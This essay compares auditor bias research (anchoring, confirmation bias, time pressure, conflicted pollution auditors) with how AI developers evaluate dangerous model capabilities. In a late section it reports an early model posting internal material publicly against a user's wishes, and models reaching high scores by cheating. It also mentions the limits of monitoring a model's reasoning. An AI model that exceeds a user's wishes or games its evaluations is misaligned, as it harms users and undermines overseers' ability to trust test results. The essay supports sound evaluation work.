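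More recent forecasts have gone out of date quickly. In late 2025, experts on a recurring panel expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score just after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant solving five, and one or two lucky successes can change the score a lot.

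The panel's forecasts next lagged behind progress on a measure from METR, the length of the longest software task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that this would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed, so more than four-fifths of the expected increase had already happened.

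In mathematics, the panel gave AI about a 20 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2030. Each problem carries a million-dollar prize. The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 40 percent in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and suggested that the prize's two-year waiting period might have lowered other people's answers. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations solved one of the problems as written in September 2026, though some experts think the written version left out an important part.

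Two months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians checked the 17-million-line proof with several computer programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The Metaculus forecast had been in the 2040s in July and was around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many people on the site don't keep their forecasts current, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

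People can also overcorrect. The market price for another famous problem, P versus NP, being solved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent within about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

### How much experts disagree

Even forecasters who make the same kind of error can give very different estimates. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold gap between two fairly ordinary respondents. Experts in the earlier study thought a model matching the top virologists would raise the risk fivefold. The choice of forecaster could therefore affect a risk estimate far more than the model's test result does.

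The range of forecasts narrowed after respondents learned the trial's results and saw each other's forecasts. This reduced noise, but seeing the same numbers can also lead people to make the same mistake.

There is much less evidence about the experts who grade a model's work. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that graders' biases and gaps in knowledge make their judgments less consistent, but give no figure for how often two graders agree. The three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1's help as 3, 3 and 0 are one example of disagreement. To measure agreement properly, researchers would need several experts to independently grade each of many answers from a model. Without that data, a developer can't tell how likely a second panel is to reach a different median.

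Disagreement among experts may also affect tests that look objective. The correct answers on SecureBio's test are the consensus of a few virologists, and other virologists with internet access averaged only about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. That score may only mean the questions are hard, but if experts often disagree about the right answer, a model could outscore them partly by agreeing more closely with the people who wrote the test.

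None of these studies gave several evaluators the same evidence about a model and compared their threshold decisions. The closest is the AI Digest's survey, which asked people to predict OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar weapons to High during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters had underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But OpenAI first gave that rating to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, so someone could have judged the model's abilities correctly and still made a bad forecast because they expected OpenAI to wait for proof.

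## Laboratory experiments on anchoring and confirmation bias in auditors

Since the early 1980s, accounting researchers have given groups of auditors the same evidence and compared their conclusions. In a typical experiment, they randomly divide auditors into two groups and vary one thing that shouldn't matter, such as when the auditors first see a number. If the groups reach consistently different conclusions, at least one is biased, even if nobody knows the right answer.

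### A number in the question

Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, tested whether auditors anchor when they estimate probabilities. *Heuristics in corporate decision making* describes one of their questions. They asked some auditors whether executives committed significant fraud at more or fewer than 10 in every 1,000 clients of the largest accounting firms, and asked others the same question with 200 in place of 10. All the auditors then estimated the number, and those first asked about 10 gave estimates about a third as high as the others did.

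The starting numbers differed by a factor of 20 and the estimates by a factor of only about three, so the auditors used some knowledge of their own. But a threefold difference can still change a threshold decision. Two equally well-informed evaluators who put the chance of a dangerous capability at 3 and 9 percent would be on opposite sides of the 5 percent cutoff in the earlier example.

People don't seem to notice anchoring. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Bazerman describes using a version of the question in class. Students who start from 10 give answers about half as high as those who start from 200, yet most say the number didn't influence them. So asking evaluators whether an earlier estimate swayed them is a poor way to find out.

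The fraud question is an imperfect test of professional judgment. Auditors examine one client at a time and rarely have to estimate how common fraud is across all companies. They might also have reasonably assumed that the researchers had a reason for mentioning 200.

*Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments* (2021) also reports evidence of anchoring among 85 auditors in Switzerland. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk* uses records from real audits instead of an experiment. After allowing for clients' actual risk, it finds that auditors acted more conservatively when a client merely looked risky by comparison, which is anchoring toward too much caution. Because the clients weren't assigned at random, however, risk that the researchers couldn't measure might explain part of the difference.

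### Seeing the client's figure too early

Auditors often check a figure in a company's accounts, such as this year's profit, by predicting it from previous years' accounts and their knowledge of the industry. They then compare the prediction with the client's figure and investigate any large gap. The check depends on making the prediction independently, because an auditor who looks at the client's figure first and predicts something close to it is partly checking the figure against itself.

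In 1982, Kinney and Uecker found that auditors who could see the client's figure made predictions closer to it than auditors who couldn't, and later researchers repeatedly found the same. Kinney and Uecker suggested that this could lead auditors to accept accounts that were seriously wrong. However, auditors who had seen the figure asked for more information about as often as those who hadn't. Further investigation might therefore have corrected the mistake, but the early experiments stopped before the auditors received the information.

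Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance of Analytical Procedures?*, continued the experiment to the auditors' final conclusion. They analysed the answers of 59 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, who had four years of experience on average. In the case, which came from a real audit, a manufacturer reported a gross profit (sales minus the cost of the goods sold) of $20.03 million, about 15 percent more than the year before. The figure was $1 million too high because managers hadn't properly updated their estimated production costs to match actual costs.

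All the auditors received three years of past accounts and predicted this year's gross profit. Thirty-one saw the client's figure before they made the prediction, and the other 28 saw it only afterward. From then on, both groups had the same information and the same instruction from a manager to investigate the increase.

The researchers gave the auditors five possible explanations. Two were innocent, such as cheaper raw materials, and three were accounting errors, one of which was the actual cause. The auditors rated how likely each explanation was, read the results of one audit test for each, ranked the tests by relevance and chose the best explanation.

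| | Saw the figure before predicting | Saw the figure after predicting |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | $19.74 million | $18.09 million |
| Average likelihood of innocent explanations (1 to 10) | 6.58 | 5.81 |
| Average likelihood of errors (1 to 10) | 4.73 | 5.17 |
| Ranked the test of the real error as most relevant | 6 of 31 | 16 of 28 |
| Chose the correct explanation | 13% | 54% |
| Chose an innocent explanation | 65% | 15% |

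Auditors who saw the figure early did no better than random guessing among five options, which would be right 20 percent of the time. The 41-point difference between the groups is uncertain because the groups were small, but the effect was probably large, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 19 to 63 points.

Seeing the figure early didn't make the average prediction less accurate. The early group's average was about $0.7 million above the true gross profit of about $19.03 million, and the other group's was about $0.9 million below it. But the early group's predictions were closer to the client's inflated figure, so they gave the auditors less reason to be suspicious. Even a fairly accurate second opinion can be useless as a check if it repeats part of the error it is meant to catch.

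Of the auditors who ranked the test of the real error as most relevant, only two of the six in the early group chose the correct explanation, compared with 14 of the 16 in the other group. The early figure may also have affected how auditors interpreted evidence they knew was important, though these numbers are very small.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about the auditors' final verdict. On a scale where 10 meant the client's figure was reasonable, the early group gave it an average of 6.16 and the other group 5.14, a difference that is barely statistically significant on a one-sided test. Before investigating, the groups had given it 6.52 and 4.29, so the gap more than halved, mainly because the other group became less suspicious. The client's figure was wrong, but on average neither group firmly rejected it.

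The experiment may have overstated the bias, because a reviewer might have caught the error in a real audit. But it may also have understated it, because auditors would then have had to think of the possible explanations themselves, and Pike and colleagues suspect that those who had seen the figure would mostly have thought of innocent ones.

### Learning the boss's opinion first

A verbal opinion can have the same effect as a number. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company was likely to stay in business. Some learned the view of the partner in charge of the audit before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it afterward. Those who learned it early interpreted individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments agreed with it more.

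Auditors in both groups knew the partner's opinion by the time they gave a final judgment, so a wish to please the partner or trust in the partner's experience can't explain the difference between the groups. Staying close to an earlier opinion may be a sensible use of prior knowledge, but that can't explain the difference either, because the partner's opinion is equally good evidence whether the auditor learns it before or after reading the file.

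In a correct calculation, it makes no difference whether the auditor hears the partner's opinion before or after reading the accounts. Suppose the odds that a company will fail start at 1 to 9, the partner's opinion should double them, and the accounts should triple them. The result is 6 to 9 in either order. If the partner formed the opinion by reading the same accounts, the auditor should give it less weight, regardless of order.

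In a second experiment, Wilks asked auditors to predict how subordinates would behave. The auditors expected subordinates to agree with a supervisor, but didn't expect them to agree more when they heard the supervisor's view earlier. Managers who don't expect this effect have little reason to withhold their opinions until others have read the evidence.

People can also develop a preference for an answer without a boss's influence. Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000), in *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, found that people choosing between two options interpreted new information as favouring whichever option was already ahead. They tested 90 auditors from KPMG and 76 salespeople from a drug company (INFORMS, *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions*, 2000). The auditors distorted information much less than the salespeople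 did, but still substantially. Telling people they would have to account for their decisions reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople and not at all among auditors, who may already have been working as if someone would check their decisions.

The first few results can influence how an evaluator interprets the rest, even if the evaluator had no opinion at the start. O'Reilly, Reisch and Leitch (2017), in *Do experienced auditors have a bias for confirmatory audit evidence?*, suggest that early information also affects which evidence auditors look for. It gives them a first impression of whether a figure is right, and they may then choose tests that are likely to confirm that impression. In a capability evaluation, someone who reads the high benchmark scores first could easily form a different impression from someone who starts with staff complaints about the model.

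The American Accounting Association's *Impact of First Impressions and Supervisor Preferences on Auditor Risk Judgments* describes an experiment by Holderness and colleagues (2022) with 124 practising auditors. First impressions of a client's staff affected how the auditors judged risk, but a supervisor who valued effective work could counteract this. A supervisor's influence therefore isn't always harmful, and its effect probably depends on whether the supervisor communicates a preferred answer or a preferred standard of work.

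### Two explanations of anchoring

Pike and colleagues explain their results with selective accessibility, the theory that seeing a number brings to mind facts consistent with it, and that those facts remain easier to recall throughout the task. An auditor who has seen a high profit might think of reasons profits could have risen and have trouble thinking of ways the accounts could be wrong. This would explain how a number shown at the start can affect which evidence the auditor finds convincing later.

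The selective accessibility theory differs from the older idea that people start at the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too early. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* argues for discarding the current version of that idea but describes new versions as promising. If the older idea is wrong, the halfway adjustments in earlier examples still illustrate how anchoring changes an estimate, but not how the evaluator arrives at it. If selective accessibility is right, telling evaluators to adjust further may do little good, because they would still be thinking mainly of facts that support the anchor.

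### Experience and professional suspicion

In 1991, Smith and Kida reviewed research on biases in auditing. *Novice and expert judgment in the presence of going concern uncertainty* (Anandarajan, Kleinman and Palmon, 2008) summarises their conclusion that common biases are often smaller when experts do tasks related to their jobs. Results from students therefore may not apply to professionals.

Smaller biases can still matter. The auditors in the gross profit experiment had extensive experience with the technique, although only about half had audited a manufacturer. Russo and colleagues found nearly as much distortion in professional decisions as in choices such as which dry cleaner to use. But the auditors' professional task was deciding which of two clients to prioritize, which isn't much like examining accounts. The evidence therefore supports Smith and Kida's conclusion that expertise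 can help, but it doesn't show that experienced people can safely ignore these biases.

Auditors don't always lean toward the client. *Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions and Over-reliance on Negative Information* reports that auditors, unlike students, approached a case with a negative mindset and relied too heavily on bad news. This is understandable, since an auditor who fails to warn of a bankruptcy usually faces worse consequences than one who worries needlessly.

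*To Restate or Not Restate* (Notre Dame Business, 2011) describes another exception, from David Ricchiute's research on whether a company should correct its published accounts. Confirmation bias didn't always prevail, and the type of information available to the audit team could influence its recommendation.

More information about the past can reduce anchoring. Presutti (1995), in *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, asked auditors from accounting firms and a government audit service to estimate the error rate in a large set of records from the rate in a sample. Adding the previous year's results appeared to weaken the influence of the sample's error rate, because the auditors became less confident that this rate was acceptable for the records as a whole. The older results may have worked as a second reference point. An evaluator who has several earlier assessments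 might similarly depend less on any one of them.

An auditor who sees a client's reassuring figure first may be too lenient, and one who starts out expecting trouble may be too harsh. These experiments therefore don't support a rule that professionals always approve what they're given.

### Checking the client's reasoning

Some figures in a company's accounts are estimates, such as the value of an asset that is rarely sold. Auditors can make their own estimate or check how managers made theirs. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015) interviewed 24 very experienced auditors for *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* and found that the auditors overwhelmingly chose to check the details of the managers' estimate.

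The auditors described verifying an estimate one element at a time, without critically analysing the whole. They said this caused problems, such as failing to notice when it was inconsistent with the company's other data or with conditions outside the company. They also relied too much on specialists to identify and challenge the most important assumptions.

An estimate can be misleading even when each assumption behind it is reasonable. Suppose an estimate depends on five assumptions, and managers choose a defensible value for each that raises the estimate by 5 percent. If the effects multiply, the estimate would be about 28 percent too high (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). An auditor who checks only whether each assumption is reasonable might approve all five, but an independent estimate would probably reveal the overstatement.

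Griffith and colleagues attributed auditors' reliance on managers' models to institutional causes rather than carelessness. Auditing standards and firms' own policies emphasised verifying the managers' model, and firms divided the necessary knowledge between auditors and specialists. Auditors applied a method that works for straightforward accounts to uncertain ones, and regulators' inspections reinforced the habit. Interviews can't show how often the method leads to a wrong conclusion, but they suggest that sincere, experienced people can end up relying on someone else's answer because of how their work is organised.

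American regulators have since changed the rules. The accounting firm KPM says the updated standard has auditors consider both evidence that supports an estimate and evidence that contradicts it. Another accounting firm, Smolin, reports that about 33 percent of the audit firms in a 2022 review said the new requirements had improved their work, while others saw limited effects. These are the firms' own opinions and don't show whether audits became more accurate.

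### The previous system card as an anchor

The previous model's system card is similar to a client's accounts from last year. Evaluators should read it, as the auditors in the gross profit experiment were right to use past accounts. Evaluators make a mistake only if they give too little weight to new evidence.

Later estimates of the same model would be more useful for detecting anchoring than a series of small increases from one model to the next. Small increases aren't enough to show anchoring, because models may really be improving gradually. Suppose a developer re-estimates the abilities of ten past models with better tests. If evaluators had anchored on each model's predecessor, most of the new estimates should be further from the predecessor's score than the original estimates were. If new estimates were equally likely to be closer or further, nine or more of the ten would be further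 only about 1 percent of the time.

Poor tests could also produce this pattern. If the original tests missed some abilities, better ones would raise the estimates, and since most new models are stronger than their predecessors, this would move the estimates further from those of their predecessors. Smaller models that are weaker than their predecessors would help distinguish the two explanations, because anchoring would make their original estimates too high, while insensitive tests would make them too low.

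### The draft conclusion as management's estimate

A developer's draft conclusion is similar to an estimate from a client's managers. At Anthropic, colleagues comment on a write-up that already contains the subject experts' analysis, much like Wilks's auditors who knew the partner's opinion early.

A good draft should persuade reviewers, so their ratings of individual results would be better evidence of bias than their agreement with the draft. Their ratings would match the pattern Wilks found if reviewers who read the draft first consistently rated the same results as more favourable to its conclusion than reviewers who read the results first. To check for this, most developers would have to start recording these ratings and when each reviewer saw the draft.

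The reviewers' comments could show the habit that Griffith and colleagues described. Reviewers might correct a sample size, question a prompt and ask for clearer wording without any of them writing down their own estimate of the risk. It would be harmless for some files to look like this, but if nearly all did, the developer would have little evidence that anyone had independently checked its conclusions.

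Outside evaluators can also anchor on a draft. METR's main estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was close to the company's own private figure. If METR's staff saw that figure before making their estimate, the agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate.

### Searching for failures

An evaluator who expects a model to fall below a threshold may look mainly for its failures, much as an auditor may look mainly for innocent explanations. Anthropic found its examples of Mythos Preview's shortcomings through this kind of search.

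A deliberate search for failures finds them in almost any model, so its results should barely change the estimate of a model's capability. Three failures in 20 randomly chosen tasks would be much more informative, because we'd expect fewer from a more capable model.

Records of what evaluators searched for and which results they double-checked would help reveal confirmation bias. Evaluators could have a good reason to recheck mainly high scores, since cheating is more likely to produce a high score than a low one. The evidence would be stronger if evaluators who expected the model to stay below the threshold searched for failures, while those who expected it to cross the threshold searched the same test records for successes.

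People searching for danger can make the opposite mistake. A tester who tries hundreds of prompts and reports only the most alarming answer has shown that the model can produce it. That may be enough if an attacker could try just as often, but if the threshold requires the model to help reliably, the tester also needs to report how many attempts failed.

### Rules, practice and feedback

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, started from opposing views of expert intuition but agreed that whether it deserves trust depends on whether the expert's environment is predictable and whether the expert has had a chance to learn how that environment works. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus that expertise develops only under certain conditions.

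Auditors meet these conditions better than capability evaluators do. They share detailed standards, even for uncertain figures. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 540 (Revised)*, the New Zealand version of an international auditing standard, covers the uncertainty, complexity and subjectivity that can make an accounting estimate wrong. An auditor who moves to a new client can therefore apply much the same rules. AI developers, by contrast, write and interpret their own thresholds, and Anthropic substantially changed two of its thresholds in 2026.

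Auditors also see many similar cases and get better feedback on them than AI evaluators do. This feedback is far from complete, because many cases of fraud by managers go undetected despite annual audits, as Bazerman notes. But an auditor who said that a company would survive the year at least learns whether it did.

Capability evaluators may never learn of their misses or false alarms. They also assess only a few models a year, often with new tests, so even an experienced evaluator may have had little chance to notice a consistent bias in their judgment.

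These differences suggest that experience protects capability evaluators less than it protects auditors, though the effects may not be the same size as in auditing. Unlike an auditor, who can't rerun a company's financial year, a developer can keep an old model, retest it with better tools and compare the results with the original decision. It can also give separate groups of evaluators the same evidence in different orders to test directly for the effect Wilks found in auditors.

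## Surveys, experiments and workload records on time pressure

A developer usually has to judge a new model before a planned launch, though it can retest an old one at any time. Auditors also work under time pressure, which takes two forms. Budget pressure means having too few paid hours for the work, and deadline pressure means having to finish by a certain day. Auditors can hide a budget overrun, but not a missed deadline, by finishing the work in their own time and not recording the hours. The budget then looks achievable to whoever sets the next one.

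### Shortcuts auditors expect from colleagues

Margheim, Kelley and Pattison (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, asked auditors to read about an upcoming audit of a small software company and predict how the people on it would behave. In the mildest version, the budget and deadline were the same as the year before, when the team had managed only with considerable effort. In the other versions, the team had about 20 percent fewer budgeted hours, about 20 percent less time before the deadline, or both. The 61 senior auditors who replied gave these average estimates of the chance that the senior auditor in the story would do each thing:

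| | Both pressures moderate | High deadline pressure | High budget pressure | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be highly effective | 87% | 76% | 74% | 48% |
| Be highly efficient | 62% | 83% | 73% | 84% |
| Accept a weak explanation from the client | 23% | 48% | 55% | 61% |
| Sign off a step prematurely | 24% | 38% | 36% | 44% |
| Under-report hours | 42% | 31% | 68% | 52% |

The auditors expected a hurried colleague to work faster but less well. Either kind of pressure alone roughly doubled the expected chance of accepting a weak explanation. The increase in premature sign-offs could be due to chance, since each column contains only 13 to 19 people. The answers are also predictions about an invented colleague rather than records of what anyone did, although auditors may be more frank about a colleague than about themselves.

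The damage may grow unevenly as time gets shorter. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996) reports that practising auditors took such shortcuts much more often as their budgets began to seem unattainable. A small cut in testing time might therefore do little harm, while a second cut of the same size does a lot.

It isn't clear whether deadline pressure or budget pressure is worse. Kelly, Margheim and Pattison, in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, found that senior auditors faced deadline pressure more often, and most found it more stressful. Pietsch and Messier (2017), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, mention an argument that deadlines threaten quality more because firms can adjust budgets but can't delay most deadlines. But in the software company study, budget pressure affected more of the senior auditor's expected behaviour.

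Audited companies can use time pressure to their advantage. Pietsch and Messier describe interviews in which employees of such companies said they could influence auditors' shortcuts by setting earlier deadlines or holding back evidence. AI developers have similar power over outside testers because they decide when access begins and what information to share. They also often have commercial reasons to move quickly.

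### Long hours and company accounts

In *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* (2018), Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues surveyed 776 current and former auditors about busy season, when firms audit the many companies whose financial year ends in December. The auditors reported working about 65 hours in an average week and 80 in the busiest, and believed that quality began to fall beyond 60 hours a week. When asked for examples of how workload raised or lowered quality, 87 percent of those who answered described a negative effect. Most blamed deadlines and staff shortages. One senior auditor recalled managers and partners who "would sign off on just about anything" as a job was ending.

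Only 12 of the 776 respondents were partners, so the survey mostly reflects the views of more junior staff. People who dislike long hours also have a reason to say that the hours harm their work.

Company accounts provide evidence that doesn't depend on auditors' opinions. In *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, López and Peters (2012) used 8,384 yearly records from 2006 to 2009 to compare companies audited in busy season with companies audited at other times. Abnormal accruals are unusually large adjustments for income or costs not yet settled in cash, and can be a sign that managers have manipulated profits. They were larger among busy-season companies, which were also more likely to meet or beat certain earnings targets. Both patterns were stronger when more of an auditor's clients had the same year-end.

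Companies with a December year-end may differ from others in ways unrelated to auditor fatigue. *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality* addresses this by following companies that change their year-end. It finds no difference in audit quality afterwards, though companies that make this change may be unusual too.

*How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks* (Mocadlo, 2016) describes studies of a 2003 change in which American regulators gave some companies less time to file their annual reports. Those companies' reported earnings became less reliable, and the companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. Because the companies didn't choose the change, this is probably better evidence that deadlines do harm, but the new rule also hurried the companies' own accountants, so auditors may not have been responsible for all of the decline.

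### What people neglect when they hurry

In an experiment, researchers can change only the time limit. McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, had auditors check a company's inventory under different amounts of time pressure. Perry (2015) explains that McDaniel measured effectiveness by multiplying the auditors' accuracy in processing evidence by the adequacy of their samples. Accuracy and sample adequacy both fell under greater pressure, although auditors worked more efficiently. Because the two scores are multiplied, modest declines in each can lower effectiveness a lot. If accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent and sample adequacy from 90 to 70 percent, for instance, effectiveness would fall from 0.81 to 0.56.

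Mocadlo studied which tasks suffer most under time pressure by giving 113 auditors either 25 or 15 minutes to complete two tasks that were supposed to take about 10 minutes each. One task had clear right answers and involved comparing sales records with supporting documents that contained three planted errors. The other required more judgment. The auditors estimated how much a company might owe to workers exposed to a hazardous chemical, and received 0 to 3 points depending on how detailed their calculation was.

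The auditors could choose which task to do first, and 67 began with the sales records. With less time, these auditors still found about two of the three errors, but their average score on the estimate fell from 1.94 to 0.94. Mocadlo argues that people save time on subjective tasks because they can do them superficially and still appear to have finished. A reviewer can spot a skipped document more easily than an estimate that someone thought too little about.

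Doing the subjective task first protected performance on it but hurt the search for errors. Among the 46 auditors who began with the estimate, having less time reduced the average score on it only from 2.21 to 1.93, but reduced the average number of errors found from 2.16 to 1.19. The auditors chose the order themselves, so some of the difference between the two groups could reflect differences between the people in them.

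In a capability evaluation, the automated tests are like the sales records, and judging whether a model would "significantly help" someone make a weapon is like the estimate. A hurried team that starts with the automated tests could fill in every section of a system card but give too little thought to that judgment, which is now the most important part.

Telling people that a task is risky may not help enough. Coram, Ng and Woodliff's *The Effect of Risk Misstatement* examined two shortcuts that auditors take under tight budgets: testing only part of a sample and accepting doubtful evidence. When the accounts were at higher risk of being wrong, auditors were less likely to take one of these shortcuts, which Pietsch and Messier identify as testing only part of the sample. Mocadlo also told some auditors that the estimate was high-risk and found no improvement in their scores, though only about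 half of the participants later remembered the risk levels of both tasks correctly.

If evaluators behave similarly, knowing that a decision is important might make them run every planned test, but they might still accept a weak explanation for an alarming score. Checking that they ran every test wouldn't reveal this problem.

### When time pressure helps

In *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, Glover (1997) found that time pressure can improve judgment. According to Perry's description of the experiment, auditors first read eight short cases and judged the risk that each company had misstated how much its customers owed it. They then read a longer case that repeated the relevant facts from one of the short ones and added irrelevant details. The irrelevant details moved auditors' judgments toward the middle of the scale, so that risky clients looked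 safer and safe clients looked riskier.

Auditors under time pressure were less affected by the irrelevant details. Glover attributed this to their filtering out these details and concentrating on what mattered. If so, a short deadline might help an evaluator who has to find a few important results in a system card of more than 200 pages. The deadline could raise or lower the risk estimate, depending on whether those results indicate more or less risk.

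Researchers often reconcile Glover's result with the others by proposing that moderate pressure improves judgment and high pressure harms it. This idea comes partly from a 1908 experiment in which mice learned under electric shocks of different strengths. The idea is hard to disprove if researchers decide how strong the pressure was only after seeing the results. Perry, for example, infers from the improved performance in Glover's experiment that the pressure must have been moderate. Margheim and colleagues describe better evidence from Choo's 1995 research, which suggested that as pressure rises, auditors first ignore irrelevant information and then relevant information too.

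Task difficulty also matters. *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness* describes an experiment with 63 public accountants in which time pressure and complexity combined to make audits less effective. According to Mocadlo, having less time made no difference on the simple task but lowered performance on the harder one. Threshold decisions are complex, so haste is more likely to harm them than help.

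Glover also gave auditors all the facts they needed. Capability evaluators have to produce most of their evidence by running the model, so they have less evidence to filter when they are rushed.

### How much time evaluators get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. METR's 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5 took ten business days, though its broader study of Anthropic's acceleration took 11 weeks.

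Testers need staff and computing power as well as time, and they usually limit how much text a model can process during a task. Outside testers gave Claude Mythos Preview simulated computer networks to attack, and Anthropic reported that the model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit. The model failed to complete one simulation, which represented the kind of network that controls industrial equipment. An attacker willing to pay for more processing might therefore have got further than the model did in testing.

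The severe time limits on the outside AI research tests caused a similar problem. In one test, Mythos Preview had to rediscover five key insights from an unpublished machine learning project. It found four, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Anthropic said Mythos Preview missed the fifth because of both limited time and weaknesses in the model, such as poor judgment about its own ideas. An evaluator would want to know how much each contributed, because only the weaknesses would count as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

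### Why haste makes models look weaker

Elicitation takes time, and most of what testers do with extra time can only raise a model's best score. More attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts. Testers have about an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once in 10 attempts, and about an 87 percent chance in 100. Testers who stop after 10 failures may conclude that the model lacks an ability that a patient attacker would soon find.

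Better software can matter just as much. In the task of making code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard software and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version. The first result fell short of the 200-fold speed-up that Anthropic equates with 8 hours of human work, while the second passed the 40-hour mark. A team without time to build the experimental version would have seen only the lower result.

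Haste also leaves less time to find mistakes in the tests. Anthropic disclosed that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do and of trusting too much in its ability to monitor them by reading their reasoning. It wasn't confident that it had found every problem of this kind. Anthropic didn't blame haste for the oversights, and a slow evaluation can contain the same mistakes, but an evaluation that ended earlier might have missed them.

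Haste can also cause false alarms if evaluators skip the checks that lower an estimate. A team with no time to review Mythos Preview's best runs could have accepted scores that the model got by cheating. In the first weeks of internal use, some people at Anthropic claimed that the model had made major research contributions on its own. The company followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. If Anthropic had decided in the first week, it would probably have overestimated the model, although it acknowledged that it had mainly followed up positive claims.

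Haste probably still causes more misses than false alarms, because reviewing the highest-scoring runs is a limited job, while testers can always try another prompt or tool. No study has compared the two, and the balance also depends on what the developer does when time runs out. If the evaluation is unfinished, a developer whose policy requires evidence that a model is below the threshold should apply safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, while one that waits for evidence that the model is above it will usually do nothing.

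### Testing before and after the official window

Developers can reasonably reply that a short official testing period understates how long they spend evaluating a model. Anthropic tests snapshots during training, and six weeks of internal use influenced its decision on Mythos Preview and automated AI research more than any formal test did. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that regular assessments of a whole company were much more promising for detecting risks from misaligned models than assessments of one model at its public release.

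Some evidence isn't available before release, no matter how long testing lasts. For example, Anthropic noted that its measure of progress up to Mythos Preview reflected help from earlier models, and that it hadn't yet seen how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on later ones.

But the extra time helps more with some thresholds than others. Staff who use a model every day for programming and research learn a lot about whether it could automate their jobs, but very little about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, which they don't normally ask it to do. The biology trials with human participants used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic compared with the released model using automated tests. If those tests are saturated, the comparison can't show whether the final version is better.

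Internal use can also be dangerous. Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first such review of any model, to look for signs that the model might damage the company's systems. The model passed. Anthropic later reported that an early version had posted internal technical material on a public website against a user's wishes. For this kind of risk, six weeks of internal use can't replace testing beforehand, because the model can do harm during those weeks.

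A developer that monitors its own service after release can catch people who use it to plan an attack, and can then block them or strengthen its filters. But it can't monitor what a thief does with a stolen copy of the model.

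## Field and archival studies of incentives and conflicts of interest

AI developers choose their outside testers, set how long they have, decide what to show them and often have a say in what they publish. Researchers have studied similar arrangements in pollution control, courts, credit ratings and financial auditing. In some of these fields, they could compare an evaluator's report with an independent measurement, which nobody can yet do for most threshold decisions.

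### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. Many plants also paid less than proper measurements would have cost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover real measurements. Independent teams then repeated the readings at a random sample of these plants,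 in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, the soot and dust in a plant's exhaust, they reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while independent measurements found 59 percent over it. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they missed 52 of every 59, or nearly nine in ten.

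Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly at plants under the new one and kept understating pollution at the others, so the improvement can't have come just from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

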